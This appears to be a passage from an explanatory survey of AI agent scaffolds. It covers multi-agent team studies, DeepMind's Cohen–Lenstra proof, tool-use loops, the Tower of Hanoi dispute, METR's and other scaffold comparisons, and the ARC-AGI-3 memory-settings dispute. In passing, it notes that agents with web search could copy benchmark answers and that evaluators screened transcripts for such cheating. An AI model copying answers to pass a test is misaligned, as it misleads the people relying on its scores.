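The results vary much more on tasks that involve tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the independent design, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without checking them. In the centralised design, a lead agent directed the others. In the decentralised design, agents debated one another, and the hybrid design combined direction with debate. All the designs had the same tools and the same limit on total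 iterations.

| Tasks | Change in score with a team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. A centralised team scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. But crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on their design, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. The single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and finish, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

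These comparisons set the same maximum number of iterations, but the amount of computation can still differ. Kim and colleagues report that coordination added 58% overhead for independent agents and 515% for hybrid teams, relative to a single agent. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. Extra computation does not readily explain the losses, because those teams did worse despite the overhead. The results for bug fixing and command-line work are less precise, since each combination ran only 20 tasks.

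Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that a team tends to help when a single agent scores below about 45% and to hurt when it scores above that. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. Each team had a lead agent, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running the same model. They capped the team's output tokens at a level based on what the single agent used.

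The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it trailed by 28 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It trailed by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

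Yang and Shi's team of agents had a serious design fault, however. The lead agent planned without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the requested database changes exactly as ordered. A better-designed team might have done better. The study is good evidence against assuming that the 45% rule holds in a new setting, but weaker evidence against using teams in customer service generally.

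### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from 1984. The fullest account, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, is *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Its headline credits a hidden version of Gemini 4, but the work combined longer thinking, repeated attempts and teams of agents with help from a mathematician.

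Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail in a quadratic field, a number system made by adding the square root of a whole number, such as −5, to the fractions. Mathematicians measure the failure with a finite object called the class group. Its 5-torsion subgroup contains the elements that give the identity, the group's equivalent of 1, when raised to the fifth power. DeepMind's main paper proves that the average size of this subgroup is exactly 2 for fields made with square roots of negative numbers. Mathematicians had proved the matching result for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average stays below some fixed limit.

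DeepMind has not released the version of Gemini 4 used for the proof. The press reports call it only an internal version and don't explain how it differs from the public one. They give no figures for tokens, attempts or hours, so nobody can work out from them how much computation the proof took.

The model ran inside Cogentic, a team of agents built by Google Research and Google DeepMind. As 新智元 describes it, a scheduler splits the problem into several directions, and provers explore them in parallel. Some reviewers then examine each draft separately, while others compare drafts from the same round to find shared mistakes. All the reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as false until shown otherwise. When a draft fails, Cogentic rechecks any intermediate results that still hold and saves them, along with the dead ends, in a permanent ledger that the next round can build on.

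Cogentic first brought the known upper bound close to the predicted size, then proved that the average is bounded, and finally proved that it equals 2. A second DeepMind system, Aletheia2, helped people understand Cogentic's long outputs and improved a related bound for 7-torsion. Aletheia2 is the successor to Aletheia, which InfoQ describes as a generator, a verifier and a reviser working together.

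The mathematician was Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic made the discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) also reports that Pagano steered the system. 新智元 gives a more detailed account, based on the paper's section on collaboration. The researchers pushed the agents from a bounded average to the exact value, but Pagano understood the central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. Pagano then turned that idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove further results, including those in a second, 70-page paper.

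Cogentic also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every logical step. The proofs passed using only Lean's standard axioms. A finished proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* likewise has no extra axioms and no placeholders for unproved steps. Lean is very close to the perfect checker in the formula above, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. DeepMind posted the papers first, with the Lean code to follow.

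Cogentic's reviewers are language models, so they can approve a false step, unlike a formal proof checker. *Turing Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction. A false result saved in the ledger could mislead many later attempts, which may be why Cogentic checks results again before saving them.

The model deserves credit for much of the mathematics. According to 新智元, Cogentic's rules forbid the scheduler to guess answers or favour a line of proof, so the scaffold organised the search without supplying number theory. The parallel attempts, the reviewers, the ledger, Lean, Pagano's work on the general method and whoever paid for the computation also contributed, but how much each did is unknown. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that working out what caused a result in such systems would require runs with matched models, computing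 budgets, rules for human intervention and stopping points. For this proof, that would mean giving the same model the same budget without Cogentic, or running Cogentic with an older model.

杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that in November 2026 Google Research posted six papers that Cogentic had produced from problem statements with no mathematician involved. Guidance like Pagano's is therefore not always necessary, although those papers still depended on the team of agents. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises OpenAI's account of solving a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours to find a solution, plus 17 more to formalise and verify it in Lean. If all the agents ran throughout the search, that was about a century of work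 for a single agent. A customer who sends one question to a public model is using a very different system, even if the model has a similar name.

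## Tools and the agent loop

More computation lets a model write more text, but the model can't look up today's news or run a test just by writing. For that it needs tools, such as a web search or a command line, which are programs that the scaffold runs when the model requests them. Tools can raise benchmark scores substantially, and they also change which ability a benchmark measures.

### How text becomes an action

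*The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of errors in tool use, prints a typical prompt for a model with tools. It lists the available functions in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The model has to write each request as a JSON object with the function's name and arguments, between tags that mark where the request begins and ends. For the failing login test described earlier, the request might be:

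```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/test_login.py"}}
```

The scaffold then runs the command and returns the output. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, it gets nothing useful back unless the scaffold handles the mistake.

The simplest agent loop takes its name from *ReAct* (2022), short for "reason and act". In the original version, the model wrote a thought, then an action such as searching Wikipedia, and then received the result. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) writes the choice of action as π(a_t | c_t), the probability of action a_t given the context c_t, which contains all the earlier actions and results. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so affects the next action. A modern version looks like this:

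```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat at most MAX_TURNS times:
    if tokens_used > TOKEN_BUDGET: return "out of tokens"
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool request: return reply
    try:
        result = run the requested tool, with a time limit
    if that fails:
        result = the error message, as text
    add result to context
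return "out of turns"
```

This loop normally stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, as in the login example. In the original ReAct, the model instead had to choose a "finish" action containing its answer. The limits on turns and tokens stop an agent that would otherwise continue indefinitely. They also affect scores, because a run that reaches a limit usually counts as a failure even if the agent was one step from finishing. The loop returns errors to the model as text so that it can try something else, such as a different file name after "file not found".

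On factual questions, ReAct beat a version that wrote actions without thoughts and roughly matched a model that reasoned without tools. Combining ReAct with reasoning without tools worked best. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that ReAct's gains in AlfWorld, a simulated household, came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Both studies predate reasoning models, which don't need worked examples to start reasoning.

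### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Developers often report two scores per model. The scores below are for three models from 2026.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | +17.3 |

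On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek's model scored 16.3 points below Mythos 5 without tools but only 4.5 below with them. One possible reason is that a search engine helps most when the model has less stored knowledge, but DeepSeek doesn't state which tools it used, so the two systems may not be comparable. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own figures. The Mythos 5 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as a reader quoted them on Hacker News, and the Mythos Preview scores come from a web page about the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

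A "with tools" score can also reflect more than the tools. Mythos Preview had web search, page downloads and code execution, but its scaffold also summarised earlier history every 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to 3 million tokens per question. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from the model working longer. An agent with web search may also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked known pages that discuss the exam, had another Claude model check the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the check confirmed that the agent had copied it.

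For problems that require long calculations, running the code can matter more than writing it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models solved a problem with a program and were then told that they could no longer run code. Their accuracy was then at most 0.4%, even though the working program and its output were still in view, and further chances to revise didn't help. When the models could run code on a harder version, the one with 30 billion weights often needed only one tool call, while the one with 4 billion needed several rounds of running and correcting its program.

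Tools can raise a model's score even when many of the tool calls don't help. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that can use tools to inspect images. A minority of well-planned runs produced most of the gain in accuracy. In many others, the model requested visual evidence and then ignored it. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that a code tool raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points but made the written reasoning shallower, especially when the model called the tool often. The tool may therefore suit users who need only a numerical answer better than those who need a proof.

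### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a dispute about how to interpret models' failures when they have no tools. The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

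The models had to write out every move without tools. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

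*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

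In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is evidently a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks. Accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than that, which Lawsen attributed to models cutting long answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, about 400 tokens into the list.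 Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for just a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

In the other experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. They could therefore produce the method, but perhaps only from memory, because programs for the puzzle are common. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for excluding tools, and compare their test to a mathematics exam that bans software because the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration.

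### Small errors over many steps

Another explanation is that the models have the right method but occasionally make mistakes in carrying it out. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, its chance of completing n moves is p^n. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy falls abruptly. With p = 0.999, it is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 1.7% for twelve.

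In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview collapsed abruptly on nine puzzles. They interpret this as a sign of brittle pattern matching, because they expect true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. But their own formula, p^n, predicts an abrupt decline for any solver that makes occasional slips, so the shape of the curve can't show whether the models are reasoning or matching patterns.

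In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a plan without having to devise it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, even the best open model they tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, although it almost never got the first addition wrong. When models could reason first and received many words at once, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. These results show that models can fail at execution even when they don't need to plan, and that reasoning before answering helps a great deal.

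*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on the Tower of Hanoi. It used ten disks throughout, with scrambled labels to prevent memorised answers, and varied only the number of moves requested. Accuracy fell the way the paper's model of accumulating small errors predicts. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. An error rate high enough to produce a first mistake around move 40 on eight disks would have made it fail the five-disk puzzle about half the time. The models probably made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

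A scaffold can catch such slips without a program that solves the puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, with more than a million moves, using fairly small models without reasoning training. Each call to the model saw the current position and produced one move. The software discarded answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, and sampled more until one move led every other by k votes. If the only rival is a single wrong move, the chance of choosing correctly is:

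**1 ÷ (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)**

If the model has a 99% chance of getting each move right, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The model still has to get each move right most of the time, but the researchers decided how to divide the task into steps.

These tests all use the same puzzle but require different things from the model:

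| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues: write every move | Carry out the whole method without a slip | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues: write a few moves at a time | Continue correctly from a given position | Failure from about eight disks |
| Lawsen: write a program | Recall or devise the method and code it | 15 disks, in a few trials |
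| Meyerson and colleagues: one move per call, with voting | Usually choose the right next move | 20 disks without an error |

Apple's results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably work through long procedures step by step without running code. They are much weaker evidence of a general inability to reason, since the same models could write the procedure as a program. For someone choosing an AI product, it matters whether a program can do the job. A coding agent can sort a million records by running a program, but it may have to read and judge a thousand complaint letters one by one.

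### METR's comparison of four loops

Commercial coding agents use more elaborate versions of the basic loop. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared two of them with its own simpler scaffolds in February 2026.

METR's version of ReAct is close to the pseudocode above. Its other scaffold, Triframe, makes several calls to the model before each action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep to-do lists. Each developer also tuned its scaffold for its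 own models.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To check whether the differences might be due to chance, it used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and recalculates the comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but Triframe's lead was not statistically significant.

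METR concludes that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference to these models' time horizons. The scaffolds may still differ moderately, since a difference of that size could be hard to detect. METR also compared the products with strong alternatives, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct.

The biggest reservation is that METR ran Claude Code and Codex with no user, whereas people normally use them interactively, checking the work and answering questions. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of starting again. In several runs of another task, it used most of its limited queries in a script that didn't print the results.

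METR also calls its adaptations of the two products rough, and thinks that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might improve them moderately. The specialised GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Too small a token budget is a less likely explanation. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, and raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed its preliminary result. METR also looked for cheating and rescored correct answers that had failed only because of extra spaces or line breaks.

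### Similar scores at different costs

Scaffolds that complete about the same number of tasks can still differ in cost and in how they fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. The main instructions were nearly identical, and each run was limited to 15 minutes. Goose and OpenHands-SDK were also limited to 40 turns, but OpenCode did not support a turn limit in this set-up.

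| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even the largest difference could be due to chance. Tokens per solved task, including those used on failures, differed by a factor of about 40. The number of turns was similar, so most of this difference came from tokens per turn. OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which it neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.

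The factor of 40 probably overstates the difference in cost. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low for a scaffold that sends its instructions and history to the model each time. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the gap may partly come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Repeated input is also often cheaper than new input. Yao, Tan and colleagues, whose comparison of scaffolds follows below, list a price for GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated input that is a tenth of the price for new input if the provider has stored it. In their tests, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose.

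The typical failures were more informative than the pass rates. Goose most often failed by stopping without committing to a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often accepted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns. OpenCode never failed by accepting a wrong solution, but it ran out of time more often. Vats and Golev found these patterns with both models and attribute them to the scaffolds. The model still mattered, since Goose ran out of turns once with Qwen and eight times with MiniMax. For a user, a wrong solution that looks finished may be worse than no solution, because someone has to notice the mistake.

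### From a right decision to finished work

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, followed agents from their decisions to the files they delivered. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose. The benchmark has 300 office and software tasks, 274 of them without images or other media. Programs check each part of the finished work and give partial credit. Each run is limited to 150 turns.

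On the 274 general tasks, about 51% of runs earned at least 80% of the available credit, but only 26% met every requirement. For nine of the ten models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points. No scaffold was best for every model. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

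Many agents made the right decision but left part of the work undone. In one task, agents reviewed expense claims against a company policy. They made the correct main rulings in 64 of 70 runs, but in 21 runs they left out an exception that applied to a claim with a missing receipt. They correctly asked for further review of that claim but did not record the full reason.

An early omission can also cause later errors in work that still looks consistent. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several people, one of whom had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In a scaffold called Hermes, the agent downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It later checked only the files it had downloaded, so the check passed despite the missing declaration. In the Goose scaffold, the same model kept both documents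 and sent no reminder.

Qwen3.8-27B scored low in Goose partly because it requested tools that Goose doesn't have. In the runs the researchers inspected, it did this 69 times, nearly always for a tool to read files. Goose has no such tool for text, and other models used its command line instead. Even when Qwen got past this error, it could still fail the task. In one job, restoring a security certificate, it eventually found a way to read the files and query the database, but it never wrote the plan it needed, and six of the required files were missing at the end. In OpenCode, the same model wrote its plan by the eighth request and carried out the recovery.

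Agents often recover from errors like these. In a general sample of runs, they recovered from about 90% of the tool errors that the researchers identified, and 403 of 1,400 fully successful runs contained at least one error of some kind. But persistence alone isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 38 requests per task in a scaffold called Nanobot and 11 in OpenClaw. Nanobot cost almost three times as much but fully completed only 25% of the tasks, compared with 31% for OpenClaw. In some Nanobot runs with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scaffold replaced tool results with a notice before the results reached the model. In one of these runs, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't begin writing its fix until request 46.

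## Memory and context management, and the dispute over ARC-AGI-3

An agent that keeps rereading the same source code may have no record of what it has read, because a model can access its earlier work only if software puts that work back into its input.

Two scaffolds can therefore run the same model on the same task but give it very different information about its earlier work. This led to a public dispute in 2026 between OpenAI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, after changing two memory settings nearly tripled a model's score.

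### What software can send back

The simplest approach is to send back the instructions, every message, every tool request and result, and the model's private reasoning with every call. This loses nothing, but the input keeps growing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call includes 100,000 tokens of history, and the hundred calls together process about 5 million. Eventually the context window fills up, and OpenAI notes that a fuller window can slightly impair performance even before then.

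Some scaffolds send the history back to the model without its private reasoning. For example, a coding agent might work out that a login test fails because two functions use different time zones. If the software keeps only the commands and their output, the next input shows which files the agent opened but not what it concluded from them. The model has to find the cause again, and it may settle on a different one. A bug in Claude Code once dropped reasoning this way. With retained reasoning, the software returns the private reasoning along with everything else, usually in a form that the customer can't read.

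Truncation deletes the oldest messages once the history passes a limit. It needs no extra call to the model, but the deleted messages may include the first test results or an early discovery about how a program works.

Compaction keeps some trace of the whole history, but the summary can leave out a detail that matters later. According to Agentpedia's guide to agent scaffolds, the main risk is losing an important exception. For example, a summary might record that a shop refunds late deliveries but omit that it doesn't refund sale items. The guide also recommends reading the current state of a task directly from the environment, since a remembered version may be out of date.

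A scaffold can also keep only the notes that a model chooses to write. Notes are short and people can read them, but the model has to recognise early which details it will need. If it records a wrong guess as a fact, that note can mislead it at every later step.

Some systems store memory in files or a database so that it remains available after a session ends. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt as it plays Pokémon. A system can also keep the full history in an external log and retrieve only the relevant parts. Strands Agents cites research in which a scaffold that does this, PRO-LONG, used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores. The log keeps the full history, but the model can still miss an entry if it doesn't search for it.

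With stored notes, one model can use what another has learned. Agno reports that notes from a stronger model raised a smaller model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 37.33 to 96.42. This is useful to companies that want routine work done cheaply. But if the notes cover the same games, the smaller model no longer has to figure out an unfamiliar game, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

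The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games. Twenty-five are public, and 55 are semi-private, meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models but does not publish them. The other 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

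Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and introduces the basic controls. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets those rules is at a disadvantage. At least two people without special training have completed every game.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the software compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for people who completed that level:

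**level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²**

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the level score is 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. An uncompleted level scores zero. Beating the human baseline earns a small bonus, but not enough to make up for levels the model never reached.

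Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A model that completes the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15, or 10%, for that game. If it had matched the baseline, it would have scored 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, so a score of 38% does not mean the model completed 38% of them. OpenAI estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

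Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can reason for as long as its settings allow before each move without directly lowering its score. ARC Prize reports the cost alongside the score.

### OpenAI's two settings

Early scores were close to zero, and ARC Prize at first attributed them to the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both models often identified what a single action did but not the rule behind it. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level without learning anything that helped on the next. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified that objects moved as mirror images but kept returning to other theories.

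OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, and traced much of it to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids. Games can last much longer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread about another model's results, reports that the model spent about 490 actions on one level.

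OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, retaining its reasoning and compacting its context instead of truncating it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The model thought less before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning, and it followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed more than the first.

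The comparison uses the same model and the same games, so it is good evidence that the official scaffold was lowering this model's score. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record on the benchmark five days earlier. OpenAI also reports only one score for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It did not run a competitor's model with equivalent settings.

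Many readers will have seen a different starting score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the official 7.8% from the semi-private games. That score and the 38.3% come from different scaffolds and different games, so the almost fivefold difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* likewise compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30.2% as a verified score, and it also comes from the official test rather than OpenAI's run on the public games.

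Scores on the public games can't easily be converted to scores on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize originally described the public games as easier, and the early scores fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.5%. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder, without explaining the reversal.

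### ARC Prize's case for a minimal scaffold

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a general system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for. If the scaffold's designers know the benchmark, they can supply part of the solution themselves. In an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

More ordinary scaffolds can have the same problem. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tested the scaffolds on the rest. In a variant of one game, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that gains from such scaffolds don't carry over to new games. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves,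 so the display and the format did not cause its original score of zero.

A shared scaffold also makes models from different companies easier to compare. Human testers got no strategy advice and no tools, so ARC Prize gave the models none either.

The official test has a small scaffold, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes it as using no harness. Some software has to send the grid to the model, pass on its moves and select which parts of the history to keep. Discarding the model's reasoning is as much a design choice as keeping it, and arguably the less natural one, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official test put GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions its training had not prepared it for.

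ARC Prize responds that a truly general system should cope by writing good notes. From the start, its prompt included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But models from OpenAI and Google often replied with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1", which left them with no notes. In June 2026 ARC Prize changed the prompt to state explicitly that models could carry context forward. It did not retest the six models already tested, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. GPT-5.5 was probably one of the models affected, so its score of 0.43% may come from a run in which it kept neither its reasoning nor any useful notes.

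After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general API settings if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs. According to Noqta, ARC Prize also holds that the main leaderboard should rank models with their reasoning settings and leave out whole products such as Codex and Claude Code.

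By this test, OpenAI's two settings are allowed, because ChatGPT and Codex already used them for other work. The boundary could be harder to enforce if a company tuned its general compaction method on puzzle games. ARC Prize expected useful scaffold ideas to move behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a way of prompting GPT-3 to a part of OpenAI's o1 model. Retained reasoning and compaction have moved partway, since the provider now runs them but customers still have to choose them. The product people buy as "the model" therefore already does some of the work of a scaffold.

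### GPT-6 Astra under both scaffolds

In September 2026 ARC Prize began to report two kinds of result. One comes from its Standard harness, a scaffold that gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The other comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these features are retained reasoning and compaction.

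ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
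| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

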